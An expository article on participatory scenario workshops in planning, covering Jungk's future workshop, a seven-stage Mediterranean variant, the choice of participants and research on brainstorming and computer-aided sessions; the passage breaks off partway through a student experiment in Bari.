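# Building scenarios of desired futures with stakeholder groups: from concerns and visions to obstacles, actions and a few alternatives

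## What these workshops are and where they came from

A participatory scenario workshop is a meeting or series of meetings at which stakeholders in an issue describe the future they would like and work out how to reach it. Stakeholders are people or organisations that affect the issue or are affected by it. Town and regional planners hold such workshops on matters like water, farmland and coasts, where decisions have effects for decades and no single authority controls the outcome. A facilitator runs the session without taking sides on the issue. If all goes well, the workshop produces a small set of scenarios, each a coherent account of one possible future and how it comes about.

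Suppose the issue is a bay with crowded beaches, rows of second homes and dirty water. The facilitator first asks for concerns, meaning what is wrong or worrying now. One participant writes that sewage reaches the beach every August, and another that young families can no longer afford the old town. The facilitator then asks everyone to forget budgets, laws and the present council, and to describe the bay as they would want it in thirty years. One such vision might be a town that stays lively all winter beside water clean enough for shellfish. In the third stage, the participants list obstacles to that vision, such as a treatment plant too small for the summer population and a council that depends on income from building permits. They then propose actions to address the obstacles, including a bigger plant and a yearly charge on second homes. The fifth stage identifies the resources these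 actions need, which here are money for the plant, legal authority to levy the charge and some support from hotel owners. In the sixth stage, the group merges its material into two or three scenarios. In one, the local economy depends on fewer visitors who stay longer; in another, it depends on fishing, farming and year-round residents. If several groups have worked side by side, a seventh stage combines their similar scenarios, leaving three or four.

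The bay is fictional, but the order of work follows the one Borri and Camarda describe for a 2002 workshop in Rabat, Morocco, in *Building Scenarios for Environmental Management and Planning*. Borri and Camarda, planning scholars at the Polytechnic of Bari in Italy, built on an older method, the future workshop of Robert Jungk and Norbert Müllert.

### Why a desired future is not a forecast

Futures researchers use the word "scenario" for many things. Puglisi (2001), in *The study of the futures*, favours Paul Schoemaker's definition of a scenario as something like a script that is detailed, shows cause and effect, and doesn't contradict itself. She also reports Larry Hirschhorn's distinction between state scenarios, which describe only future conditions, and process scenarios, which describe how those conditions came about. The vision of the clean bay is a state scenario, and adding the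 treatment plant, the charge and the hotel owners makes it a process scenario.

An exploratory scenario starts from the present and describes where it could lead, whether or not people want that future. It might describe what would happen to the bay if building continued at the present rate, or if summers became too hot for tourists. A normative scenario starts from a future that people want and describes how to reach it. Working backwards from that future to the steps before it is called backcasting. Both kinds need an accurate picture of the present, and neither is a prediction. *Participatory scenario planning*, by Hamann, Hichert and Sitas, describes scenario planners as setting out to explore the uncertainties of the future.

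Normative scenarios are especially easy to mistake for optimistic forecasts. According to Puglisi, a forecaster assumes that the future extends the present, that it follows regular patterns, and that no surprise will interrupt them. Given those assumptions, the forecaster can estimate next decade's population or water demand. But a projected trend leaves out decisions not yet made. Puglisi therefore finds trend analysis useful for describing the conditions around a decision that the decision-maker cannot change.

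A normative scenario concerns the part of the future that people can change. Participants who write that the bay is clean in thirty years are describing a future they want, not estimating its odds, so a bay that is still dirty by then would not by itself prove them wrong. They can still misjudge facts such as the size of the plant or the council's legal powers. If every route to the vision depends on something impossible, the scenario has failed as a plan, even if the vision is attractive.

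A scenario for a distant year also gives planners little direct guidance on next year's budget. Barbanente and Khakee (2003), in *Influencing ideas and inspirations. Scenarios as an instrument in evaluation*, call the link between such scenarios and near-term policy "tenuous". They conclude that planners can use the scenarios mainly to compare present preferences with distant aspirations. For the bay, a council could ask whether a new marina fits any of the futures that residents described, but it could not use those futures to work out whether the marina will make money.

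### Jungk and Müllert's future workshop

After the Second World War, many social critics believed that technology had taken over modern life. It seemed to them that nuclear weapons, computing and the arms industry developed by their own logic and that societies could only adapt. This view, called technological determinism, leaves citizens little to decide. Jungk, a German-born writer on the future and an opponent of nuclear energy, shared the critics' worry but wanted to find a remedy.

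According to *Future Workshops*, an account by the Robert-Jungk-Bibliothek, a library in Salzburg, governments, armies and companies had understood by the early 1960s that knowledge about possible futures was a form of power. They hired experts to design futures that suited them, while the people who would have to live in those futures had hardly any influence. Jungk objected to this, and his aim was "turning the affected into the involved".

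Jungk drew on other people's ideas to turn his aim into a procedure, as Schwendinger (2012) describes most fully in *Zukunftswerkstätten*. In 1950s Italy he had come to know the movement of the social reformer Danilo Dolci. The experience persuaded him that people had abilities they never used, partly because they had learned to feel inferior to experts. The idea that one might invent a future came from the physicist Dennis Gabor, and much of the structure of the sessions came from Alex Osborn's brainstorming, in which a group collects ideas freely.

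Jungk also interviewed people in Vienna, where he had set up an institute for questions of the future in 1964. He asked passers-by in the city centre what they hoped for from the future, and they named things like a new car, a bigger flat or a washing machine. Jungk was disappointed because he had hoped to hear that people wanted a part in shaping society, and he blamed advertising for their answers. That may have been unfair to people who lacked these things. The interviews explain a good deal about the method, because they convinced Jungk that a bare question about the future brings out ready-made wishes and that people need some preparation before they can answer it differently.

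The procedure took about a decade to settle. Jungk's 1973 version had four phases (critical, creative, testing and tactical), and in 1978 he added a fifth, a "social experiment" in which people would try out their results in real life. Most facilitators now follow the form that Jungk and his student assistant, Müllert, published in their 1981 book. It has three core phases, with preparation before and follow-up after.

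During preparation, the organisers set the topic, arrange the room and materials, and explain the rules. In the critique phase, the participants say what is wrong, briefly and without discussion. The fantasy phase begins by turning the main criticisms into positive statements. The group develops these into pictures of an ideal future, and the facilitators forbid remarks such as "much too expensive". In the implementation phase, the participants return to present conditions, test which ideas could work, and draw up a plan of action.

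One example is a 2009 workshop in Salzburg that the provincial government commissioned on the economic integration of immigrants. Fifty people came, and 28 chose to work on young people and 22 on adults. In the youth group, people complained, among other things, that local and immigrant teenagers kept to themselves out of prejudice and lack of interest, and that immigrant parents had weaker contact with schools and often lacked information. In the fantasy phase, the group turned these complaints into a future in which the teenagers ran projects together, partly through sport, and schools approached immigrant associations of their own accord. The work on schooling ended with plans for two projects: street basketball tournaments and a box of stories in several languages for use in class. Both are sensible but much smaller than the vision, and on the face of it neither does much about the parents.

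Jungk and Müllert considered three days ideal, and Puglisi gives the same figure, adding that organisers can stretch or shorten each phase. Workshops have since become shorter, and Schwendinger puts the usual length at half a day to two days, with some "short workshops" of one and a half to three hours. Walter Spielmann, then head of the Jungk library, told Schwendinger that earlier workshops questioned power and party politics far more, whereas groups now mostly look for practical improvements in their everyday situation. The method remains in use, and the library alone has run more than a hundred projects with it. The European scenario workshop, as Participedia describes it, has the same three phases, although experts write its scenarios for the participants to examine.

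### From three phases to seven stages

The seven-stage version grew out of a project that the European Union financed from 1998 to 2003 (dates from Borri, Camarda and Grassini, 2006, *Distributed Knowledge in Environmental Planning*). The project was a "Concerted Action", a type of EU grant for coordinating research teams. Borri coordinated it, and it aimed to support policies for sustainable development around the Mediterranean, above all for soil and water. The first workshop, in Tunis, dealt with the pressure between farming and urban growth. The second, in Izmir, Turkey, in 2001, dealt with the coastal zone. *Technology, democracy and planning* (Camarda and Giordano, 2003) lists mass tourism, second homes, and pollution from industry and towns among the problems there. The third, in Rabat, was about globalisation versus local resources, with a Euro-Mediterranean free trade zone in prospect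 and 2030 as the horizon. The teams first used their scenario-building approach in Izmir and amended it for Rabat.

The change to the method is easiest to see beside Jungk's own versions.

| Jungk, 1973 | Jungk and Müllert, 1981 | Borri and Camarda, for Rabat |
|---|---|---|
| Critical phase | Critique | 1. Concerns |
| Creative phase | Fantasy | 2. Visions |
| Testing phase | Implementation | 3. Obstacles |
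| Tactical phase | Implementation | 4. Actions; 5. Resources |
| – | – | 6. Merging within each group |
| – | – | 7. Merging across groups |

The match with 1973 is loose, and Borri and Camarda do not claim it, but it suggests that they partly undid an earlier simplification when they split up the implementation phase. The content of stages three to five was not new, since the 1981 form already had participants look for obstacles and ways around them. The staged version adds an order. A group finishes a list of obstacles before it proposes actions, and names the actions before it asks what they would cost and who would have to agree.

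The structure is added at this point because the passage from fantasy to implementation is difficult. sowi-online's *Zukunftswerkstatt*, a German guide for teachers, calls it the method's predetermined breaking point, because wishes have to turn into feasible steps. The guide recommends starting with the ideas that have the best chances, to spare participants a "reality shock". This protects morale but favours small projects. A separate list of obstacles produces a great deal more material to handle, but it helps people keep the large vision in view for longer, since they can ask what blocks it before deciding whether to give it up.

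Borri and Camarda describe their approach as a variant of strategic choice, a planning method by John Friend and Allen Hickling, as later developed in futures research. Friend and Hickling treat planning as a continuing series of linked decisions made under uncertainty. Borri and Camarda don't list what they took from the method, but their concern with alternatives that a public authority could choose between is closer to Friend and Hickling's approach than to that of Jungk, who wanted citizens to leave with projects of their own.

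The workshops borrow more clearly from Delphi. In a Delphi exercise the organisers question people repeatedly and anonymously, show them the group's answers after each round, and let them revise their own. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used it to draw a common judgement out of experts. The Bari team used a modified form in the critique phase so that participants would begin from a shared list of problems. In Rabat eleven people produced 63 concerns, so some such method was necessary. Delphi suits the fantasy phase less well, because its rounds push opinions together and a workshop meant to end in several different scenarios has to keep some of them apart. Borri and Camarda wanted agreement on a few visions but warned against losing the richness of the images. They noted that organisers sometimes replace Delphi in this phase, or mix it with tools that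 leave more room for argument.

They took the assumption behind the whole sequence from Warren Ziegler, who wrote on envisioning as a discipline that groups have to learn. The assumption is that people are broadly discontented with the present, and that this discontent produces a strong wish for change. Without it, there would be little point in starting with complaints. Jungk's passers-by in Vienna are an awkward case for this assumption, because they wanted change only in their own kitchens and garages. Discontent may be necessary for a vision of a whole region, but it is evidently not enough to produce one.

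The two merging stages have no counterpart in Jungk. The plan for Rabat was to have three groups of experts, from public associations, universities and non-governmental organisations. If each group produced two or three scenarios, the seventh stage would reduce the resulting six to nine to three or four. A larger and more mixed body of stakeholders, including non-experts, would then judge whether these were plausible. Scheduling and distance prevented the organisers from bringing the three groups together, and they had trouble finding many ordinary residents. A single mixed group of officials, academics and people from non-governmental organisations therefore did the work, and the process had no seventh stage. Camarda and Giordano report that in Tunis established power had narrowed participation further, to government officials. Jungk had devised the future workshop for people whom the experts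 left out, and Borri and Camarda say they chose it partly because it involves non-experts.

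## Choosing the question, the participants and the groups

Before participants list their concerns, the organisers have to decide what question the workshop will address, how large an area it will cover and how far ahead to plan. These decisions also determine who has a stake. If the question for the bay is how to clean the water, the stakeholders include the water company, the hotels and the swimmers. Asking how people in the town should earn a living in thirty years adds young families who have already moved away, and they are much harder to invite.

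### The question, the area and the horizon

The question should be wide enough for people to want different things. According to Participedia's *Scenario Workshop* (2012), an entry in an online catalogue of participation methods, scenario workshops do not suit narrow issues. If a treatment plant has only three possible sites, for example, engineers can compare them without a workshop. A question can also be too wide for the participants to act on. The people in Rabat discussed globalisation, but could probably do little about the terms of a free trade zone.

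The area a workshop covers should include both the cause of the problem and someone with authority over it. If most of the sewage in a bay comes down a river from another town, a workshop for the bay alone will end with a list of obstacles that nobody present can act on.

The horizon in Rabat was 28 years, and in the critique phase Borri and Camarda also had the participants look back over the previous twenty. The scenarios in DESIRA's *D3.1 Comparative Scenario Synthesis Report* (2024), on digital technology in farming, forestry and rural communities, were set only ten years ahead. Ten years is a long time for digital tools, which change quickly, but a short time for a coast, where most of today's buildings and sewers will still be in use. The horizon should be long enough for participants to imagine that a problem they feel stuck with has gone, but the longer it is, the less reason officials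 have to treat the result as their business.

The method also needs people who can act on the result. Khakee, a planning scholar who co-wrote studies of the Tunis and Izmir workshops, writes in *From scenario building to sustained commitment in the future* (2003) that participants must assume they can influence the future and that what they say matters. If the council has already signed the contract for a marina, that assumption is false, and a public hearing on the contract would be more honest than a scenario workshop.

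Discontent is the other condition, and organisers can easily check for it by asking a dozen people beforehand what they would change. If the answers are vague or contented, a different kind of meeting would be better. Khakee suggests a later check. He expects participatory scenarios to provoke people, and suspects that something is wrong with their contents if they don't.

Organisers usually set the question themselves. Andersen, Hansen and Selin (2021), in *Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning*, reviewed 30 European projects and found that researchers and experts had started all but two. Local people started the other two. In the Austrian town of Korneuburg, concerned citizens began a project on the town's future, and in south-western France, people involved in growing cash crops assembled their own team of experts. One team, working on Swiss mountain regions, struggled to get politicians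 to use its results and later decided that it should have involved them from the start.

### Finding the participants

Khakee describes selection as a sequence in which the organisers first identify the stakeholders, map the associations and networks they belong to, and choose representatives from that map. Next, they ask the stakeholders about their concerns, expectations and interests, and work out what each group could contribute to the scenario. The stakeholders then negotiate until they agree on a final version.

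The map should cover informal networks as well as formal ones. An organiser who works from a register of associations will find the bay's hotel owners but miss the cleaners who come in by bus from inland villages, whose only network may be a shared lift home. Asking for concerns early lets the organisers correct the map, for example if several people mention bus times but none of the chosen representatives uses the bus.

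The negotiation at the end fits less well with a workshop meant to produce alternatives. Khakee intends it to produce a single scenario that everyone accepts, often as a compromise. If the group keeps three scenarios, its members need to agree only that each one fairly describes a future some of them want.

Khakee counts every member of a community as a stakeholder in its local plan, but notes that nobody can involve them all. He estimates that questions about the future interest about 2% of a community. He took this figure from international studies of interest in futures issues within organisations, not from a community survey, and he presents the conclusions he draws from it as conditional.

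If he is right, a thousand people in a town of 50,000 would be interested. If the organisers drew twenty participants by lot, the chance that none of them came from that thousand would be about two in three. An open invitation would attract mostly the interested thousand, who may not resemble the other 49,000 in age, schooling or free time. This is why Khakee calls representativeness crucial. However, someone with no interest in the future as such may care a great deal about sewage in August, so the figure probably exaggerates the difficulty when the question is well chosen.

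Andersen and colleagues found that project teams rarely explained in detail how they had chosen participants. Those that did mostly used one of three approaches. Some teams drew up a list at their desks and called it a stakeholder analysis. Others used snowballing, in which the people already invited name others. Snowballing reaches a network quickly but tends to stay inside it. A third group set criteria for the kinds of people needed and a minimum number of each kind before looking for individuals, which gives organisers less opportunity to build the categories around people they already know.

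Only five of the 30 projects explicitly reported including citizens, and some of those citizens were rather prominent. In a project on a Swiss mountain canton, the participants from the general public were mainly teachers and pastors. In another, on a river basin in Portugal, the citizens included teachers, presidents of student associations and leaders of environmental and women's groups. Such people are often well informed and used to speaking for others, but their views are a poor guide to what people outside any organisation would say.

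Khakee also wants a few "key persons", people from everyday life who will propose ideas that seem unrealistic at first and put up with the criticism. They are useful in the fantasy phase, when a group of careful delegates may produce little. Organisers should not count them towards representativeness, since they were chosen for being unusual.

People chosen for a workshop may not attend. A Swedish forestry project invited 70 stakeholders to a half-day workshop, and 14 came. Many of the intended participants ran small businesses and could not spare the unpaid time. Another project held three workshops, attended by 57, 9 and 20 people. In both cases the organisers could have chosen well and still ended up with a skewed group, so the attendance list is better evidence of the group's balance than the invitation list.

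### Sweden, Turkey and Tunis compared

Khakee compared the Tunis and Izmir workshops with a participatory scenario exercise that a Swedish local government had run. The table summarises his comparison. NGO stands for non-governmental organisation.

| | Sweden | Turkey (Izmir) | Tunis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Local government, working upwards from district councils and study circles | The Concerted Action and Ege University, with a few NGO representatives | The Concerted Action and two ministries, under strong central control |
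| Key persons | Mostly local officials and politicians; some effort to find others | Mostly local officials; some NGO and business people | Senior civil servants; a few academics and professional bodies |
| How stakeholders came in | Study circles, public campaigns, activities for households, firms and NGOs | Professional contacts; some snowballing among NGOs | Selection so narrow that it excluded real involvement |
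| Government and NGOs | Bias towards government; no measures against it | Government in the majority | Only NGOs that the government had approved |
| Form of dialogue | Study circles, meetings, outdoor activities, questionnaires; brainstorming only for officials, business and NGOs | Questionnaires and brainstorming among the chosen participants | Questionnaires and brainstorming among the chosen participants |
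| Who sorted the ideas | Local officials, arbitrarily | The participants, selectively | The participants, selectively |
| How the scenarios took shape | No particular method; simple tabulation | The group identified alternatives while brainstorming | The group identified alternatives while brainstorming |
| Sharing the vision | Political compromise, unclear ownership; results public, but only officials and politicians debated them | NGO representatives wanted to spread it; nobody took steps to | Not discussed, despite interest in participation |

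Sweden was by far the best at reaching people. Households could take part there, whereas people in Izmir more or less had to know someone, and people in Tunis had to be acceptable to the state. But in Sweden, local officials sorted the ideas when they prepared the final scenarios, so a resident could attend a study circle for months and have no say in which of its ideas were kept. The much narrower groups in Izmir and Tunis sorted their own ideas.

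An organiser who wants broad participation therefore has to arrange separately who contributes and who selects, because broad contribution does not ensure broad selection. None of the three exercises managed both, and none produced a vision that the wider community clearly shared. The Swedish exercise came closest by publishing its results.

The comparison is one scholar's judgement, without counts, and the Swedish case differs from the others in more than recruitment, since a council with its own staff can do things that a visiting research team cannot. But Khakee was judging work he had been part of, and he was harder on it than an earlier paper he co-wrote. *Scenario building for Metropolitan Tunis* (Barbanente, Khakee and Puglisi, 2002) called the modified future workshop there "quite successful". The two verdicts are compatible, because the people who came to the Tunis workshop may well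 have used their imagination freely, as the 2002 paper reports, even though the selection had left most stakeholders out.

### Separate groups, mixed groups, or one after the other

Once the organisers know who is coming, they have to decide how to divide the participants into groups. They can group people by role, mix roles in every group, or start with single-role groups and mix them later.

Puzio, Ricaurte and colleagues (2020), in *Patterns, anticipation and participatory futures*, describe a workshop in Mali where 38 people, including farmers, journalists, forest officers, policymakers and local leaders, worked together from the start to produce scenarios. They argue for mixed groups because experts working alone may overlook the experience of the people their plans affect, and so understand the problem too narrowly.

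Mixed groups are harder for participants with the least standing. Andersen and colleagues report on a forestry project in a Slovak national park that included members of a minority, about 95% of whom had only primary schooling. Earlier public meetings had gone badly for them, and they held back. One said that "they won't take our comments seriously anyway". According to Khakee, ordinary residents likewise fear that nobody will take their experience seriously, while organised interests find the residents' arguments fuzzy. He still recommends that they confront each other's ideas, with a facilitator who helps people unused to public speaking and allows for different ways of making a point.

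The European scenario workshop combines the two arrangements. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised on technology policy, developed the method in the early 1990s, and Participedia dates the European Commission's pilot version to 1994. The usual role groups are residents, politricians, business people and experts. According to *Stakeholder views, common methodology*, from the EU project INPROFOOD, a workshop has 15 to 25 people and lasts one or two days. INPROFOOD used the method from 2012 to 2013 to ask how governments should plan research on food and health. It had three role groups (public bodies, business, and non-profit organisations without business ties), and participants wrote the scenarios themselves, with a worst case to avoid and a best case to aim for.

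Maastricht University's *Stakeholder views, case study* describes the French workshops, in which each role group wrote the worst case separately and mixed groups wrote the best case. The non-profit groups feared a top-down system in which stakeholders never consulted each other, while the business groups feared research unrelated to problems on the ground. The business groups' notes on research funding contain only the remark "ignorance on the topic?". In a mixed group, someone from a ministry would probably have filled that gap, and no one would have noticed it. The workshops had 19 and 13 participants, so these contrasts may reflect a few individuals, but they are the kind of difference that working in separate groups can reveal.

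INPROFOOD also separated people by influence. Gemen, Breda and colleagues explain in *Stakeholder engagement in food and health innovation research programming* that each country was to hold three workshops, one for national bodies and two for regional and smaller ones, so that a large association would not overshadow a small firm. To keep the choice of participants from looking arbitrary, the organisers drew organisations by lot from public lists or issued open calls. They invited organisations to send delegates, and individual citizens could not apply.

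According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, 35 of the 39 planned workshops took place, in 13 countries. They drew 529 people from 490 organisations, an average of about 15 people per workshop, which was at the bottom of the intended range. Belgium, France, Spain and the United Kingdom each had to merge two workshops because too few people signed up. Only 101 of the organisations were non-profits without business ties. This was fewer than the organisers had wanted, even though they had let such groups of any size join any of the three workshops planned in each country. Another 153 organisations were public bodies, and 160 were business associations or firms.

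A separate evaluator judged INPROFOOD's events, using documents, observation and questionnaires. He compared each event with the organisers' own aims, with the participants' ideas of a good event, and with a standard for how much of the participants' knowledge reached the written record. The organisers' aims were too vague to be the only standard. Every event had some imbalance among its participants, so selecting people by lottery had not produced an even mix. In some countries the second and third workshops were better than the first because the organisers had acted on the criticism. The evaluator also advised against relying on groups to write fair reports of their own discussions, and recommended audio recording or dedicated note-takers. This affects the balance of power too, because the person writing on the flipchart decides whose remarks are recorded.

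INPROFOOD's organisers concluded that personal invitations and follow-up calls were almost essential, and that civil society groups needed money for travel. Open calls took less work but might not attract enough people without costly advertising. Trained facilitators could stop one person from dominating, as long as someone briefed them first.

Separating participants by influence protects small organisations but limits their contact with powerful ones. Participants in these workshops complained of closed circles and hidden networks in research funding. The owner of a small food firm with the same complaint would have raised it with other small organisations and regional officials, and would have had little chance of a reply from a national ministry. Because all the countries followed the same plan, there is no way to tell from the project whether fully mixed workshops would have done worse.

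Starting with single-role groups and then mixing them seems best when there are enough people. Participants can work out what they think among equals, then defend it to someone who disagrees. This arrangement needs more people than organisers tend to expect. Fifteen participants in three roles make groups of five, and late withdrawals can empty one of them. In France, 12 of the 25 people registered dropped out. With a single mixed group as small as Rabat's, the facilitator has to do most of the work of protecting less powerful participants.

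### Who writes the scenarios

Even a balanced group may end up only commenting on what experts have written. In PRELUDE, a European land-use project that Andersen and colleagues reviewed, the stakeholders had full responsibility for the scenarios, while the experts and the sponsor, the European Environment Agency, supported them. The participants felt strongly that the results were theirs, and the project team thought this responsibility had led them to look for common solutions instead of repeating fixed positions. Other researchers have found that local participants may know too little about outside conditions and so write storylines that conflict with scientific knowledge. This is a stronger reason to have experts available than to let them write the scenarios.

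Counts of who writes the scenarios are rare, but *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) provides one for 59 computing research papers, published between 2015 and early 2025, that used scenarios to explore new technologies. AI was the main subject of 21 of them. In 20% of the papers, people without professional training in the technology or its field wrote the scenarios alone, and in another 27% they wrote them jointly with experts. In a further 17%, experts wrote the scenarios and non-experts evaluated them.

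Barnett and colleagues also graded how much power the participants had. In 21 papers the researchers only consulted them, for instance by asking them to rank or comment on ready-made options. In 13 the participants could change what the researchers had drafted, and in 17 they helped to create the scenarios but had less authority than the researchers. In five the participants owned the process, meaning that they helped design everything and had authority over the outcome. The remaining three papers involved no participants.

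Only non-experts did the writing in the five papers where participants owned the process, and in seven others where the researchers kept more control. An organiser can therefore let non-experts do all the writing and still decide the question, the categories and what happens to the text afterwards. In one of the five papers, members of ovaHimba communities in Namibia and Angola walked through their surroundings together and discussed what technology they would want there, with some help from the researchers.

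## Choosing between talk, paper and software

Organisers can collect participants' views in three main ways. In an open discussion, people speak in turn and someone writes their points on a flipchart. With cards, everyone writes at once, one item to a card, and the facilitator pins the cards to a wall. With networked software, everyone types at once and the items appear anonymously on the other participants' screens.

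Suppose a hotel cleaner at the workshop on the bay thinks of the last bus home while a hotel owner is talking about parking. In an open discusssion, she has to remember her point until he finishes, and then make it in front of a man who may employ her. Psychologists call the problem of waiting production blocking and the fear of being judged evaluation apprehension. If participants write on cards, she doesn't have to wait, and if the cards are unsigned, she is much less exposed. Software removes both problems if she is comfortable with a keyboard.

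### Why talking groups produce fewer ideas

Alex Osborn, whose brainstorming shaped the future workshop, claimed in 1957 that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, reviewed the experiments that had tested this. In the first, from 1958, people had twelve minutes to produce ideas, either alone or in groups of four. The researchers then pooled the ideas of four people who had worked alone, counting duplicates once. These "nominal groups" had nearly twice as many different ideas as the talking groups. Of the 22 experiments, 18 favoured people working alone. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

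The evidence on quality is less clear. People working alone did better in all six experiments that added up the quality scores of every idea, but that total rises almost automatically with the number of ideas. Other measures of quality gave no consistent result.

Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments in Tübingen, Germany, to find the cause. They began with free riding, the possibility that people in a group relax because others will do the work. They gave 48 schoolboys fifteen minutes to suggest how relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers" might improve. Boys who expected the researchers to compare them as individuals produced more ideas than boys who expected only a comparison of pooled totals. Even among those who expected individual comparison, a talking group of four averaged 32 ideas, against 84 from four boys working alone, so free riding could explain only a small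 part of the gap.

Fear of judgement had a larger effect. In the second experiment, 36 students worked alone, and one of their topics was how to improve life in the suburbs, which a planning workshop might also use. Students without an audience averaged about 63 ideas on this topic, compared with 31 for those who believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror and 37 for those who expected other students to watch a film of them.

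The third experiment tested the effects of fear and talking together. Among students who expected to be compared individually, an audience cut the output of four people working alone from 102 ideas to 66, and that of talking groups from about 53 to 40. Even with an audience, four students working alone produced more ideas than four talking without one. Fear reduces the number of ideas, but it apparently wasn't the main reason the talking groups produced fewer.

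The fourth experiment tested the effect of waiting to speak. Sixty students suggested ways to reduce unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms, each with lights that showed when another group member was speaking, and had to stay silent until all the lights were off.

| Arrangement | Average number of ideas from four people |
|---|---|
| Talking together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing each other | 38 |
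| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing each other | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights on, free to speak at any time | 103 |
| Working alone, no lights | 106 |

Having to wait roughly halved the output, even for students who could not hear one another and so did not have to worry about distraction or criticism. Lack of time did not explain the drop either, since talk filled only 73% of the session in the ordinary groups. A later paper, *Production blocking and idea generation* (2003), reports three experiments that imposed delays on people at computer terminals. Long delays disrupted how people organised their ideas, and unpredictable delays made their thinking less flexible. People in a discussion can easily face both kinds of delay, because they don't know when a speaker, such as the hotel owner, will finish.

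The lights experiment had only three groups of four for each arrangement, but the differences were very large and agree with the earlier studies. The results on fear are harder to apply to a stakeholder workshop, because the Tübingen students were equals and none of them depended on another for a job or a building permit. In a 1969 experiment that Diehl and Stroebe discuss, people who were told that everyone else in their group had experience of brainstorming offered the fewest ideas and reported feeling more inhibited. Diehl and Stroebe suspect that these people left the work to the supposed experts. Whatever the reason, residents who sit beside officials may say little, and the laboratory figures probably understate the problem.

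### Cards, keyboards and the work of sorting

Cards are the cheapest remedy. Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy (2018), in *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*, describe groups that write ideas on slips of paper and pass them round or pile them in the middle of the table for others to read. When they compared writing with talking in a short workshop session, writing produced twice as many ideas. For groups that do talk, they recommend a rule against elaborating or telling stories, which can greatly increase the number of ideas. The rule suits a company looking for product names better than a group collecting concerns, because planners may learn more from a resident's account of the week her children fell ill after swimming than from the words "dirty water".

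Software helps most in larger groups. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Brainstorming Electronically* reports five studies, with more than 800 people in total, by researchers who also ran such sessions for companies and public bodies. Groups of four produced 25% to 50% more ideas on computers than in conversation, and groups of twelve produced nearly 200% more. This is consistent with production blocking, because only one person can speak at a time in a conversation, so more people have to wait in a larger group.

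The article also recommends software over working alone, but these figures compare software only with talking. For four people, working alone may well be better than software, since it roughly doubled the output in the Tübingen experiments. This comparison is rough because the studies differed in many ways, but it gives the organiser of a small workshop little reason to hire computers just to get more ideas.

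The article also follows ten employees of an insurance company through a day of looking for ways to cut costs. They typed more than 85 ideas in 20 minutes, then spent about an hour and a half removing duplicates and sorting the rest. This left 49 ideas in seven categories, from which they chose eight ideas to carry out. Sorting took four to five times as long as typing, even though the employees worked for the same firm and largely agreed on the categories. Stakeholders in a bay would probably need longer. The article also warns that an idea one person considers a duplicate may be an important variant to someone else, and advises keeping an idea when the group cannot agree whether to drop it.

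Groups that talk do some of this sorting as they go, because people tend not to repeat a point they have just heard. Borri and Camarda noticed the difference in Rabat, where anonymous typing encouraged people to contribute but also produced many similar items, which their staff had to group by hand afterwards.

Paulus and colleagues point out that people typing their ideas can still ignore everyone else's, and that groups evaluate ideas better face to face. Their findings favour writing first and talking afterwards. For about fifteen people in one room and a small budget, I would use cards followed by discussion by default. Software is worth considering for bigger groups or when the organisers need a full record.

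Workshop ideas often remain at the level of a first description, and facilitators have to work them out later from notes and memory. In *Citizen E-Participation*, Poser, Küstermann and Bittner tried to have participants document their ideas during the meeting. They had watched three citizen workshops and talked to the people running them. They designed a 95-minute session for subgroups of six to ten people, in which participants type ideas under prepared categories, sort them into subcategories, develop them and vote. Their evaluation suggested that such a session could yield more developed ideas and better documentation. The prepared categories save time but give the organisers some control over the answers. For example, a concern about the last bus has no obvious place if the headings for the bay are water, housing and tourism.

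### Izmir with and without computers

The Mediterranean team ran a face-to-face session and a computer-aided session in parallel in Izmir in 2001, using a similar approach to building scenarios in both. Khakee, Barbanente, Camarda and Puglisi published the comparison as "With or without" in the Journal of Futures Studies in 2002.

The team mainly hoped that computers would speed up the exchange of questionnaires in the Delphi round on local problems. It chose MeetingWorks, a program for staff and executive meetings. An operator runs the agenda from one computer, while participants enter ideas, votes and comments on their own. The program was designed to help colleagues agree on a project, but the workshop was meant to produce several alternatives.

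The clearest gain from using software was a record of each step, which Camarda and Giordano report let the team later trace how the group had reached its results. In the face-to-face session, much of the reasoning had stayed implicit and was hard to reconstruct. Looking back on the whole Mediterranean project, Borri and colleagues add that people expressed more opinions, could see the collected material at once, and exchanged it with hardly any filtering by facilitators. This gives facilitators less control over what the group records.

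But the session was slow. Many participants, especially the older ones, had great difficulty starting, and the group could use the program properly only with constant help from technicians. One young participant from an NGO arrived late, refused all help and still caught up. MIT Sloan Management Review puts training for this type of software at less than five minutes, which may be true of office staff in a purpose-built room. In Izmir the program made contributing easier for some people and harder for others, including many of the senior participants. An organiser who looked only at the number of items would miss this, because a few confident typists can produce a long list.

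The participants also kept stopping to talk briefly with each other, to make the exchange by computer easier. Camarda and Giordano call this a paradox in a computer-aided session, but people seem to have needed to talk about what they were reading. Organisers could plan time for these conversations.

Borri and colleagues list other drawbacks of the project's computer sessions. The medium was cold and unstimulating, and it led to errors. Participants worked through long, repetitive lists and found it hard to keep the overall picture in mind. Many routine steps were a "black box", so people saw a merged list or a ranking without seeing how the program had produced it. A researcher can use the log to trace these steps later, but that doesn't help participants who are unsure during the session what has happened to their ideas.

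Anonymity also has limits. In Rabat, participants could not see who had written what, but Borri and Camarda note that a later analysis could trace the responses back to the people who wrote them. A junior official would want to know this before criticising a ministry, so organisers should explain beforehand who will have access to the log and for how long.

One pair of sessions cannot show which method is better in general, since each session had its own participants and mood. The reported problems with the computers are still convincing, because the people who reported them wanted the software to work and went on to use it in Rabat. These people also credit the technicians and facilitators with much of what went well in Izmir, so an organiser who chooses software to save on staff will probably be disappointed.

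### What students did when they saw each other's ideas

The Izmir sessions did not settle whether people change their minds when they read what others have written. Borri and colleagues tested this with students at the Polytechnic of Bari and reported the results in *Group Decision and Negotiation*. They asked the students to imagine a region of southern Italy in 20 to 30 years, including what would become of its local identities and environments under globalisation.

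In the first session, five urban planning students each typed five images of the future into their own computer and scored them from 1 to 5 without seeing anyone else's. The program then displayed all 25 images, and each student picked the five most important and scored them. After seeing the results, the students picked and scored five again. Sixteen images received votes the first time and 14 the second.

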